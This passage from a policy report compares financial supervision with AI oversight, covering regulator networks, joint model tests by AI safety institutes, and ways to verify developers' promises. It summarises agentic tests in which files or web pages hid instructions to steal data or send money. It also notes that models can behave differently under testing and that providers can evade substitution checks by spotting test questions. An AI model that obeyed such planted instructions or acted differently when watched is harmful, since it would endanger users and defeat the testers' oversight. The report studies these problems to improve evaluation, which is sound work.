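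Both studies found that supervision reduced risk, but they measured what happened when supervisors were absent or paid more attention, and the supervisors had legal powers throughout. A visit from a supervisor who can only advise may have a different effect from a visit by one who can issue orders.

### Countries that gave their supervisors more power

To test the effect of legal powers, researchers need to compare places with different laws. Barth, Caprio and Levine (2004) did this in *Bank regulation and supervision*, using a World Bank survey of banking authorities in 107 countries. They built an index of official power from more than a dozen yes-or-no questions, such as whether the supervisor could stop a bank from paying dividends or order it to set money aside for losses. They compared the index with how developed and efficient each country's banks were, how many of their loans had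 gone bad, and whether the country had suffered a banking crisis.

Giving bank supervisors more power was not associated with better results. Countries tended to do better when the law forced banks to disclose accurate information and gave private investors reason to monitor them. The economists called their findings tentative, but they warned governments against relying too heavily on direct supervision, partly because officials with more power over banks may use it to help their friends or themselves.

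The survey recorded what the law allowed, so a supervisor who never used a power scored the same as one who used it every month. Countries may also strengthen their supervisors in response to banking trouble, in which case strong supervisors and weak banks would appear together even if the powers help. With one observation per country, it is hard to separate the effect of the law from other differences between countries such as Denmark and Indonesia.

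Even with these weaknesses, the study is evidence that passing a law is not enough. It also gives limited support to voluntary testing, because the disclosure associated with better banking was compulsory and required someone with legal power to punish banks that published false accounts. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a duty on developers to publish accurate test results and incident reports.

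### The ability and the will to act

*The Making of Good Supervision* (Viñals and Fiechter 2010), written for the International Monetary Fund after the financial crisis, argued that supervisors need both the ability and the will to act. Ability includes legal authority, but also enough money and staff, and working relationships with other agencies. The will to act depends on a clear mandate, independence from politicians and the industry, and an obligation to account for decisions. Supervisors have to be willing to say no to a bank even when it is making money and most people see no problem.

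The thrift district had legal authority but lost much of its ability to supervise when it lost the staff. American banks with state charters offer a better test of supervisors' willingness to act. After a reform in 1994, state and federal examiners took turns examining many of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, on a timetable that did not depend on how a bank was doing. Agarwal and colleagues used ratings from 1996 to 2010 to compare how the two kinds of examiner graded the same banks under the same rules.

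The federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as the state examiners, who were more likely to raise ratings. The largest differences were in the score for management, which depends most on the examiner's judgement. After federal examinations, banks reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios. The study interprets this as evidence that the federal examiners had made the banks face problems.

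The study offers some evidence that the leniency did harm, although a stricter rating is not necessarily more accurate. States whose examiners were most lenient relative to federal examiners had more bank failures, and those failures were more costly. Other differences between the states could explain part of this pattern. In its published abstract, *Inconsistent Regulators* concludes only that inconsistency "may adversely impact" how well regulation works, which is more cautious than the draft. The main comparison leaves out banks that already had poor ratings, and most of the banks in it were small.

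Concern for the local economy was an important reason for the states' leniency. State examiners were more lenient where unemployment was high, presumably because strict supervision could reduce lending when people most needed jobs. They were also more lenient where their agencies lacked money and trained staff. The evidence did not support the popular theory that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for them.

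### Thirty-one findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly. The bank was a member of the Federal Reserve System, and its supervisors had full powers to order corrections and impose penalties.

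The Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, counted 31 supervisory findings that were unresolved when Silicon Valley Bank failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. In the summer of 2022, supervisors lowered the bank's governance rating and began to prepare an informal agreement to make it fix its risk management, but they had not completed it by the time the bank failed.

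A high count of findings can mean that examiners were alert, but not that they had found the most dangerous fault. From 2020 onwards, examiners noted weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding about them until November 2022, when the bonds had already lost much of their value. More findings about committees and procedures would probably not have saved the bank, but an early order to hold fewer long-term bonds might have.

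Some staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure in earlier years to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, treated this change of culture as one cause of the failure, but his predecessor, Randal Quarles, disputed that. Both men had a stake, since Quarles had overseen the changes and Barr wanted to reverse some of them. Other causes given in the review were poor management at the bank, looser rules for banks of its size and supervisors' failure to see how vulnerable it had become.

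### The dispute over examiners' criticism

American regulators have since made it harder for examiners to criticise banks formally. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to reserve most formal criticism for practices that could materially harm a bank's finances, and to define an "unsafe or unsound practice" more narrowly. In 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged federal regulators to scrap such policies, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She argued that making it harder to issue or escalate criticism could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of growing risks from AI.

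Supporters of the change can also fairly point out that Silicon Valley Bank's examiners wrote many findings about process while the bank's bonds lost value. A rule directing examiners to serious financial risks might have helped. But interest-rate risk was a serious financial risk under any definition, and the examiners were slow partly because they wanted more evidence. A higher standard of proof could make such delays longer.

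Computer security is harder to fit into a test based on financial harm. An examiner who finds that too many employees can change a bank's payments software, as in the earlier example, may struggle to show how large a loss this would cause. If AI makes such faults easier to exploit, the bank has less time to fix them after the first clear sign of danger. With such a test, regulators can weaken a supervisor's use of its powers without asking Congress to repeal any of them.

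### What carries over to AI

The case for legal powers is strongest where a firm and its supervisor disagree. The institutes have had their best results so far with faults that developers wanted to fix, and banks also tend to fix such faults without much pressure. The Bank of England's and the SEC's informal methods worked less well when a firm had little to gain from cooperating or when caution would have cost it money. Both cases are consistent with Cox's claim that voluntary supervision fails, but neither proves it.

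The evidence on staffing is stronger. Two supervisors could not watch almost 500 thrifts, whatever their legal powers. If Congress gave CAISI a bank supervisor's powers but left its budget at about $15 million a year, it would have the expertise to check very little of what it could order. More money and skilled staff would improve its work even without new powers, but it still could not require developers to act on its findings.

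An AI authority could also face the pressures that made state bank examiners lenient. Governments want the jobs and investment that AI companies bring, and Lutnick asked CAISI to promote American innovation. *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, compares AI with medicines, financial services and climate policy in Britain. It warns that giving regulators a second goal such as innovation or competitiveness can compromise safety without much benefit to the public, and concludes that voluntary schemes are no substitute for regulators that have real enforcement powers. These conclusions are informed judgements based on case studies and interviews, not measured effects.

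Smakman and Davies also accept that no other industry is a perfect analogy for AI. The most important difference is that a bank supervisor can start with a capital ratio. The ratio is imperfect, as Bear Stearns showed, but the bank and its supervisor agree on what they are measuring. AI has no agreed measure of soundness, as the conflicting tests of GPT-6 Astra showed. A supervisor with the power to stop that release would have had to decide whether AISI's results or OpenAI's mattered more, and OpenAI would have had reasonable grounds to challenge the decision in court.

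A model's behaviour can also change when its developer updates it or a customer uses it for a new purpose. Bank examiners know roughly what makes a loan likely to go bad, because banks have made millions of similar loans. Testers have much less evidence to draw on when a model gains an ability that no earlier model had.

Without an agreed measure, it would also be hard to tell whether AI supervision was working. The thrift study could compare hundreds of firms by the share of risky investments on their books. But there are few frontier developers, and they often change their products and safeguards at the same time. If a developer had fewer incidents after a new authority began to inspect it, researchers could not easily determine whether the inspections were the reason.

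Deposit insurance also gives a public body a financial reason to act early, because the insurance fund pays when a bank fails. There is no equivalent public fund for harm that AI models do to strangers, so no agency has to explain rising costs to the legislature.

Bank supervisors have also had more than a century of failures to learn from. For example, the 1991 rules for banks with falling capital came out of the thrift failures of the 1980s. Smakman and Davies note that other British regulatory systems also grew in response to harm, and argue that policymakers can set up AI regulators early and adjust their work as evidence arrives. Starting early is reasonable for powers to inspect and ask questions, which are useful under almost any theory of what makes AI dangerous. It is riskier for detailed technical limits, because a developer could meet the wrong limit and still be dangerous, just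 as Bear Stearns met its capital requirement and still collapsed.

A financial supervisor can close a bank over a weekend, move its insured deposits to another bank and let customers use their money on Monday. An AI supervisor with similar powers could order a developer to switch off a model that runs only on the developer's own computers. But once a developer has published a model's weights, other people can keep copies, and closing the developer would not remove them.

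## Exchanging information between national authorities

A supervisor's legal powers mostly stop at its own country's border, but the firms it supervises do business in many countries. Financial supervisors therefore use their powers on each other's behalf. A regulator in London can ask one in Washington for an American broker's records, which the Washington regulator can force the broker to produce. The ten members of the AI network exchange testing methods and results. Most cannot compel evidence for themselves, so they cannot compel it for a foreign partner either.

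### The case for networks of regulators

Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American international lawyer, argued in *A New World Order* (2004) that states increasingly deal with each other through their separate parts, such as courts and regulators, which talk directly to their foreign counterparts. Bank regulators can carry out what they agree under powers they already have, while foreign ministries may need a treaty and then new domestic laws before their agreement changes anything. Slaughter thought that networks of this kind could do much of what a world authority would do, without anyone having to create one.

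In *The Architecture of International Cooperation* (2002), the American lawyer Kal Raustiala studied networks of national regulators in securities, competition and environmental policy. He found that these networks spread the rules and methods of the strongest agencies, often American ones. Weaker agencies got training and a model to copy, while stronger ones got partners abroad who could collect evidence for them. He expected networks to support treaties more than replace them, because agencies that already work together are better at carrying out a treaty.

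The SEC's early dealings with Switzerland show why a regulator's powers at home matter so much for exchanging information across borders. In 1981 the SEC was investigating suspicious trades that a Swiss bank had placed in New York, and the bank said Swiss secrecy law prevented it from naming its customers. The bank disclosed the names after an American judge threatened it with a fine of $50,000 a day. The two governments signed a memorandum on insider trading the next year. In 1988 Congress allowed the SEC to compel evidence for a foreign regulator even when the conduct under investigation would be legal in the United States. The SEC must consider whether the foreign regulator would do the same in return and whether helping would harm the American public interest.

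### Verdier's reply

Pierre-Hugues Verdier, in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), objected that regulators are not free to pursue the world's interest because they answer to domestic legislatures, ministers and industries. If a regulator accepts a rule that drives its banks' customers to foreign competitors, it will face opposition at home, even if the rule makes banking safer everywhere.

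On this view, what a network can achieve depends on the problem. Discussion among experts is enough when every country gains from using the same form for requests and none gains from using a different one. Agreement is much harder when each country prefers the standard that suits its own firms, because some countries have to lose and a network cannot decide which ones or compensate them. If a country can gain by secretly breaking its promise, the network has no inspectors to catch it and no penalties to impose.

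The first international agreement on bank capital fits Verdier's argument well. In the 1980s American banks complained that Japanese competitors could lend more cheaply because they held less capital. In January 1987 the American and British authorities announced a common standard, which they might also have applied to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan then accepted a common standard, and the Basel Committee published it in 1988. The committee held the meetings and did the technical work, but the prospect of restricted access to two large financial markets probably did more to settle the dispute.

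Slaughter and Raustiala can accept most of this history, since the American and British regulators could make that threat only because they had real powers at home. The main disagreement is over how far such powers, and the habit of working together, can keep a network's members cooperating once their interests diverge.

### Proving legal powers before joining

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the securities regulators' network, requires any authority that wants to sign its *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002, revised 2012) to fill in a questionnaire about its legal powers and attach the laws it relies on. According to IOSCO's *MoU FAQS*, the questionnaire includes whether the authority can take statements, whether firms have to keep records, and whether any secrecy law would stop the authority from sharing what it collects.

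Enforcement specialists from other members check the answers against the laws. They check only whether the authority has the powers, so one that seldom uses them can still pass. A screening group then makes a recommendation to a committee of senior regulators, which decides. Before rejecting an applicant, the committee must tell it in writing which provisions the applicant lacks the legal power to meet. The applicant can ask for a hearing and reapply once its legislature has granted the missing powers.

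South Korea and Uruguay were initially listed among the members that needed to make changes, and later signed in full, according to A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO's Fight*. IOSCO has also put pressure on non-signatories. *IOSCO* (2013), a note by the law firm CMS, describes a resolution to gradually reduce their influence on key decisions, on the ground that their countries could become safe havens for wrongdoers. Securities regulators must now sign to qualify for full membership.

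The memorandum had eight signatories in its first year, 129 by its twentieth anniversary (IOSCO, 2022) and 131 in February 2026 (IOSCO, 2026). Although the network had no treaty or court, it gave regulators a reason to ask their own legislatures for more power, because membership was worth having and the entry test was about law, which outsiders can read.

### How one regulator asks another for evidence

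Suppose someone buys shares in a British company through a New York broker two days before a takeover bid sends the price up. The FCA suspects insider dealing and writes to the SEC. The FCA's request must describe the facts, the evidence it wants, how that evidence would help, the laws that may have been broken and any need for special care. The FCA should also pass on anything it knows about who holds the records. In an emergency, it can telephone first and send the signed document afterwards.

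The SEC hands over what it already has on file and requires the broker to produce the rest. The memorandum covers records detailed enough to reconstruct each trade, including the movement of money through bank and brokerage accounts. It also covers records that identify the beneficial owner, the person who really controls the account. The SEC can also question the people involved. If American law permits, someone from the FCA may sit in and supply questions. The SEC may not refuse just because the conduct would have been lawful in the United States.

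The FCA may use the evidence for the purpose stated in its request and for closely related ones, such as a civil case or a criminal prosecution over the same trades. It needs the SEC's consent to use the bank records for anything else. Both regulators keep the request itself confidential. If a court orders the FCA to disclose the evidence, the FCA must warn the SEC before complying and claim any legal exemption that applies. These rules make it easier for the SEC to share evidence early, because it knows what will happen to the documents.

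The SEC can refuse a request on four grounds: the request would require it to break domestic law, the request does not follow the memorandum's procedure, the American authorities have already prosecuted or punished the same people over the same facts, or helping would be against the public interest or "essential national interest". The last ground is broad enough to cover almost any case a government cares about. A regulator that refuses must give reasons and consult the one that asked.

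The memorandum is not legally binding, and a signatory can leave on 30 days' notice, so Verdier's worry applies to it. But regulators' use of it grew from 56 requests in 2003 to 5,532 in 2021, according to IOSCO. Some of that growth comes from the larger number of signatories, and the count doesn't measure how quickly or fully the recipients answered. Most requests are also easy cases in Verdier's sense, because few governments want to protect an insider dealer and every regulator expects to need help itself soon.

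### Why fewer regulators have signed the 2017 version

IOSCO added a second memorandum with a longer list of powers in 2017, and its *EMMoU Frequently Asked Questions* summarises the main additions. A signatory must be able to obtain auditors' working papers and to compel a witness to attend an interview, with a sanction for not attending. It must help a foreign regulator freeze assets, or at least explain how to do so under local law. Full signatories can also obtain recordings that regulated firms keep. They can get subscriber records from internet and telephone companies, but not the content of calls and messages. A regulator that lacks the powers over internet and telephone records can sign up to the other powers alone.

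IOSCO's *Text of the EMMoU* allows for differences between legal systems. A witness can be compelled to attend but keeps any right not to answer. A regulator may also rely on a court or prosecutor to get the evidence, but only if the process is quick, confidential and reasonably certain, and repeated appeals cannot block it. A signatory that intends to refuse a request must first consult the authority that made it, then explain the refusal in writing.

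Far fewer regulators have signed this version. Kenya, Malaysia and Spain joined in May 2025, bringing the number of signatories from 27 to 30, according to Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Malaysia Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU* (2025). IOSCO kept the older memorandum in force for everyone else, so it lost no members by introducing the stricter standard. An AI network could similarly form an inner group of institutes whose legislatures had given them powers, though at present that group would be very small.

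### Home and host supervisors

Bank supervisors also need to ensure that someone oversees the whole of a bank with offices in several countries. They divide the work between the home supervisor, in the country where the bank has its head office, and host supervisors, in the other countries where it operates. The Basel Committee set out the first version of this division in 1975, a year after the German authorities closed Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, in the middle of an international trading day. Banks abroad had paid Herstatt German marks and never received the dollars they were owed in return.

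The home supervisor examines the group's consolidated accounts, which include its foreign offices, so that a bank cannot hide a loss by moving it to another country. The host supervisor's role depends on the legal form of the office. A subsidiary is a separate company with its own capital, and the host licenses and examines it much like a local bank. A branch is legally part of the foreign bank, so the host has to rely more on the home supervisor. For the largest banks, the supervisors also meet in a "college", where they compare findings and plan their examinations.

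The arrangement fails if no home supervisor sees the whole bank. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International had its holding company in Luxembourg, its main banking companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and most of its management in London. Regulators closed it in July 1991 after auditors found massive fraud. The Basel Committee then recommended that every international bank have a home supervisor able to supervise the whole group, and that host authorities restrict banks without one. Congress imposed a similar requirement on foreign banks that wanted to open offices in the United States.

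Cooperation between national authorities can also fail when the home country puts its own citizens first. Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, took deposits from about 300,000 British savers through a London branch called Icesave, and Iceland was mainly responsible for supervising the bank's financial soundness. When Landsbanki collapsed in October 2008, Iceland moved domestic deposits into a new bank and left foreign deposits in the old one. Britain froze Landsbanki's British assets and paid the savers itself. Verdier's argument predicts this behaviour. Host supervisors have since been more inclined to insist on subsidiaries, which they can control on their own.

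For most frontier AI models, the United States is the home country and Britain is one of many host countries. But no authority has the home supervisor's job of examining the whole company, and most host countries have not made access to information a condition of entering their markets.

### American audit inspectors in China

The United States did set such a condition for Chinese companies that wanted to sell shares to Americans. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed in the United States. Inspectors read the working papers from some of a firm's audits to check whether the auditor had enough evidence to approve the accounts. Most countries allow these inspections, but China refused them for well over a decade on grounds of sovereignty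 and state secrecy.

Agreements between agencies did not give the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, enough access to audit records in China. China's securities regulator signed IOSCO's 2002 memorandum in 2007, but the memorandum does not list audit papers among the records it covers. In 2013 the PCAOB reached a separate agreement with the Chinese authorities on documents for investigations, but it later complained that it received too little, and it still could not carry out regular inspections. Chinese companies kept their American listings in the meantime, so the Chinese authorities had little reason to give way.

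Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act in December 2020, months after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. The Act requires the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB has been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that it could not fully inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, which started the three-year count. About 200 companies, including Alibaba, were at risk of a trading ban.

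The PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. The PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and its inspectors would see complete working papers and could interview the auditors' staff. The Chinese regulator described the terms somewhat differently, saying that the Americans would receive the papers through Chinese authorities and that Chinese officials would take part in the interviews. The PCAOB decided to judge the agreement by how it worked in practice, and sent more than 30 people to Hong Kong from September to November. In December it announced that it had received complete access for the first time. Later that month Congress shortened the period before a trading ban to two years, to maintain the threat.

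The PCAOB's results, published in May 2023, covered eight audits, four by KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and four by PwC in Hong Kong. In seven of the eight, including all four by KPMG Huazhen, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. That did not mean the companies' accounts were false. Nor does the figure represent Chinese auditing in general, because inspectors deliberately pick risky audits and the PCAOB said that high deficiency rates are common in a first inspection. But investors had relied on these firms for years without any American inspector seeing their work.

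The case supports Verdier on the main point, since one credible threat from a legislature achieved more than two decades of contact between regulators. It also partly supports Slaughter and Raustiala. Congress could threaten a ban, but only regulators who knew what an inspection involves could write terms that both sides could sign and recognise whether the access was real.

### The AI network has no entry test

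The AI network does not ask its members questions like IOSCO's. Governments chose the ten founders by invitation, and the founders are still the only members. Kenya belongs to both networks. Its capital markets regulator had to prove that it could compel witnesses and obtain audit papers before it signed IOSCO's 2017 memorandum, but Kenya's representatives in the AI network did not have to show that they could compel anything.

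The founders did not require members to have the power to demand information from developers. This is reasonable for a scientific body, because Kenya's specialists can test a model in Kiswahili whatever legal powers they have. The requirement would also have excluded AISI and CAISI.

Britain is the network's coordinator for 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the job as turning what members have learned into more detailed guidance. The American account of the network is more political. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will keep advocating for American interests there. Verdier would expect this of a government agency, and most other members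 presumably promote their national interests too, but less openly.

### Three joint tests

The members' main joint work has been to test the same models and compare notes.

| Date | Models | Tasks | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Safety prompts in ten languages, cyber tasks | Mainly Singapore (languages) and Britain (cyber) |
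| July 2025 | Unnamed | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, cyber tasks | Mainly Singapore (fraud and leaks); Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia (cyber) |

The first test was meant to show whether the institutes would get the same results, so it used well-known public question sets on which leading models already scored near the top. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore initially measured 89.9% correct on the mathematics questions and the United States 96.4%. The teams shared their code and logs and found that they had used different methods to extract the final answer from the model's text and different limits on how long the model could write. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%, and Britain's was 94.8%.

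On the reading test, Britain scored the model at 73.3 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7, and no correction could remove the gap. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent time improving the instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. None of these scores is a mistake. The American score is closer to what the model can do with skilled help, and the British score is closer to what it does for someone who simply asks. If a law had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only in the United States.

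A joint exercise in February 2025 tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists six other participants. The participants produced 6,000 new translated prompts on subjects such as privacy and crime, and a second AI model graded the answers. The grades looked fairly similar across languages, but people who spoke the languages checked them and found errors in several, especially languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

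Human reviewers did not always agree with each other either, even with detailed instructions. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up changed the results. For the cyber tasks, the members agreed on prompts and software beforehand, which saved much of the checking they had needed in November. The members warned readers not to take the results as a sign that either model was unsafe or ready for release, a warning that a study of testing methods needs but that would make a bank examiner's report useless.

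The July 2025 test dealt with agents and again aimed to improve testing methods rather than rank models, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) explains. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Two models each received 156 tasks per language. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user made a harmless request, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or send money. The tools were simulated, so nobody could be harmed.

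The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller in about 23%. These figures are rough because each model was run only once in each language, and failures include harmless tasks that the agent could not complete. The disagreements over grading are more informative. One AI grader differed from the human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Sometimes an agent started on a crime and then stopped to ask a question. The human reviewers counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some graders passed it because the agent had not finished.

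In the cyber part, the three testing teams started from the same settings and changed one thing at a time, such as the instructions, the tools or the randomness of the model's answers. Most changes made little difference. The choice of task set mattered most, and more randomness hurt one model's performance but not the other's. The most directly useful result for future testers is that five attempts at a task were almost as informative as ten. A single attempt is weak evidence, because the models solved many of the easier tasks on some attempts and failed them on others.

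The United States, where most frontier developers are based, is not listed among the July participants in the network's first joint study of agents. The testers did, however, use software that CAISI had written.

### The agreements of 2026

In February 2026 the network published the points its members agreed on. Testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, report their methods so that others can repeat them, check their results for faults, state their uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. Each point addresses a problem that the joint tests had exposed. The members left open how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it, how much detail a standard report should require, and which information testers should share at all.

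The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first full guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July, when members met in Seoul. It is for outside evaluators, many of them private, who run existing tests that a computer can grade. It advises them to check a sample of the automatic grades against human judgement. It also settles part of the problem from the 2024 reading test by recommending that everyone grade answers in the same way, while allowing testers to prompt each model differently if they want to know the most it can do.

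The document does not cover attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, judgements by subject experts, a model's tendency to misbehave, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, or the interpretation of results. These subjects matter most for frontier models and make up much of AISI's own work. The network had reason to start with the easier part, and it plans guidance on agents next.

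UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper in which Canada's institute argues for openness about a test's purpose and methods, but "selective disclosure" of details that could help an attacker, such as questions about biological weapons or working ways to bypass a safeguard. This is sensible advice on publication, but it does not cover what one government may tell another in confidence. IOSCO's memorandum covers that in two detailed articles.

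### What the members do not exchange

Members of the AI network have shared code, logs, translations and results, mostly for models that anyone can download. The closest exchange has been between the American and British institutes, which in late 2024 jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, with both companies' consent, and published their findings.

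AI safety institutes have a harder time getting evidence for each other when a company does not want to give it. If Canada's institute suspected that an American developer had found a dangerous ability in its own tests and told nobody, it could ask CAISI for help, but CAISI could only ask the developer, which could decline. The EU AI Office could demand documents if the model were on sale in Europe, but only to enforce European law, not to collect evidence for Canada. A legislature that gave an AI authority the power to demand information would have to decide whether the authority could also use that power on behalf of foreign partners, as the SEC can.

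Institutes must also be careful about sharing what developers give them voluntarily. A developer can threaten to cooperate less with AISI if it shares the developer's information, whereas a broker cannot use that threat to stop the SEC from sharing its records with the FCA. An institute that shares too freely may soon stop receiving information from developers.

The network has so far worked on the kind of problem that, by Verdier's distinction, networks solve well. All ten members benefit when their tests give comparable results, and no country's industry loses. The members have not had to settle a conflict in which one of them would lose, for example if a British finding delayed an American product. The dispute over AISI's access in September 2026 was such a conflict, and by the available accounts a British minister raised it directly with the White House.

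China does not belong to the network, although it is home to some of the strongest AI developers outside the United States. Several Chinese research bodies set up an association in early 2025 as a counterpart to the institutes, but the association has no seat in the network. Australia repeated the network's Mandarin tests that February. In finance, by contrast, Chinese authorities sit on the Basel Committee and have signed IOSCO's memorandum.

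The members can still download and test the models that Chinese companies publish without asking anyone. But they have no counterpart to ask about an unreleased model or an incident inside a Chinese company. The 2022 audit agreement is a precedent for getting sensitive information out of China, but in that case Chinese companies wanted American investors, and Congress could bar them from American markets. The AI network controls no market, and one of its leading members takes part to counter authoritarian influence, so the network has little to offer Beijing in exchange.

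## What a network without powers can and cannot verify

When a developer agrees to a check, an institute without legal powers can learn as much from it as a supervisor could by ordering one. But the developer can refuse other checks and keep quiet about things an outsider would not know to ask about. How much the network can verify therefore depends on what the developer has promised.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how states could check each other's promises about AI, and suggests that the same approaches could help a government check companies. It argues that physical access, such as inspecting a data centre, can often replace the ideal technical methods, many of which are not yet feasible. This is little help to the network, because most of its members cannot demand access.

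The table takes five promises that a developer might make. The last column covers what outsiders could observe without the developer's help.

| Promise | Evidence needed | Is consent enough? | What outside observation adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A submitted model lacks a dangerous ability | Skilled tests with safeguards off | Mostly, for that model | Little before release |
| The released model is the one tested | The weights, or a trusted record of the tested model's answers | Yes, if checks continue after release | Comparison of the public product with that record |
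| No training run exceeded a compute limit | A complete list of chips and what they did | Only for declared sites | Satellite images, power use, chip sales, whistleblowers |
| No stronger model is in use inside the company | Internal records, interviews, access to systems | Only if access covers the whole company | Mainly whistleblowers |
| The company reports serious incidents | Logs, and accounts from staff and victims | No, because omissions stay hidden | Victims, other companies, whistleblowers |

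### A submitted model lacks a dangerous ability

Tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model takes control of a simulated company network, the testers know it can do so, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions, the right tools or more attempts.

If a model fails a task in 60 out of 60 independent attempts, testers can be about 95% confident that it succeeds less than 5% of the time under those conditions. But a model that succeeds 1% of the time would more likely than not fail all 60 attempts. A criminal who used that model to attempt the task 300 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

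A model may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the broader point that today's tests often fail to predict real-world performance.

Legal powers would not solve these problems. If a developer hands over a model with its safeguards off and allows enough time, a statute would not improve the test. Such tests can also be fast. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, AISI published an evaluation of Claude Mythos within a week of Anthropic deciding that the model was too dangerous for general release. AISI warned that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure.

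### The released model is the one tested

After an institute's test, a developer can train the model further, change its safeguards, or answer some customers with a smaller model that costs less to run. Researchers call the last practice model substitution, and in several recent papers they have tried to detect it from the answers customers receive.

The method in *KBF* (2026) tests whether a seller has substituted a cheaper model, using questions near the edge of the original model's knowledge, where its answers are stable but the substitute's often differ. Across 16 commercial services, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved the seller money, and it raised no false alarms when comparing a model with itself. However, it was designed to catch dishonest middlemen and uses the developer's own service as the reference. An institute that doubts the developer needs its own reference,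 such as the answers it recorded during its pre-release test.

The check in *API-TAIL* (2026) needs nothing from the service except the text it returns, but the auditor must also run the claimed model on its own computers. That requires the model's weights, which developers do not always give to institutes.

A determined provider can defeat many such checks. It can use the substitute for only some requests, which makes the substitution harder to detect statistically, or it can recognise well-known test questions and answer those with the promised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software method that was both widely usable and reliable against such a provider. The most robust option it examined was a sealed part of a chip that can issue a signed record of the code and weights it is running. The provider has to install this hardware and agree to share the records.

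Permitted changes to a model also make verification harder. *CertClaim* (2026) reports that existing methods either accuse honest providers after such changes or miss models derived from the claimed one. It proposes including the permitted changes in the claim, so that the auditor tests whether any permitted version could explain all the answers. Institutes would need something similar, because they often test a model without the safeguards that the public version has. They could define "the same model" as the same weights plus a list of safeguards, and test again if the developer changes either.

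If these terms were agreed in advance, the developer's consent could be enough for an institute to verify this promise. If the developer later became less helpful, the institute could also keep checking the public product, provided the institute had kept a good enough record.

### No training run exceeded a compute limit

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. It appeals to designers of international agreements because large training runs need many specialised chips, which are easier to count than a model's abilities are to measure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or ways of verifying them. Four set a strict limit on a training run, and these limits vary a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

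With the developer's consent, inspectors can gather most of the evidence at a data centre it has declared. They can watch the chips, install meters and repeat parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match.

A simple electricity meter may be enough to spot undeclared training at a data centre. During training, thousands of chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, which gives the site's power use a rhythm that serving customers does not produce. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found in simulations that a meter outside the operator's control would detect most hidden training runs. An operator could disguise the rhythm, but this would make training considerably more expensive.

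This evidence comes entirely from simulated power data, and other work with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calls it an open question how well such measurements can limit the amount of hidden computing. Installing the meter also requires the operator's permission or a legal right of entry.

Establishing that there are no undeclared data centres is harder. Satellites can help, because large AI data centres need distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 10,000 of them draw about 10 megawatts. A site a tenth of that size is harder to identify because it uses the same kind of cooling as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre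 shipping container.

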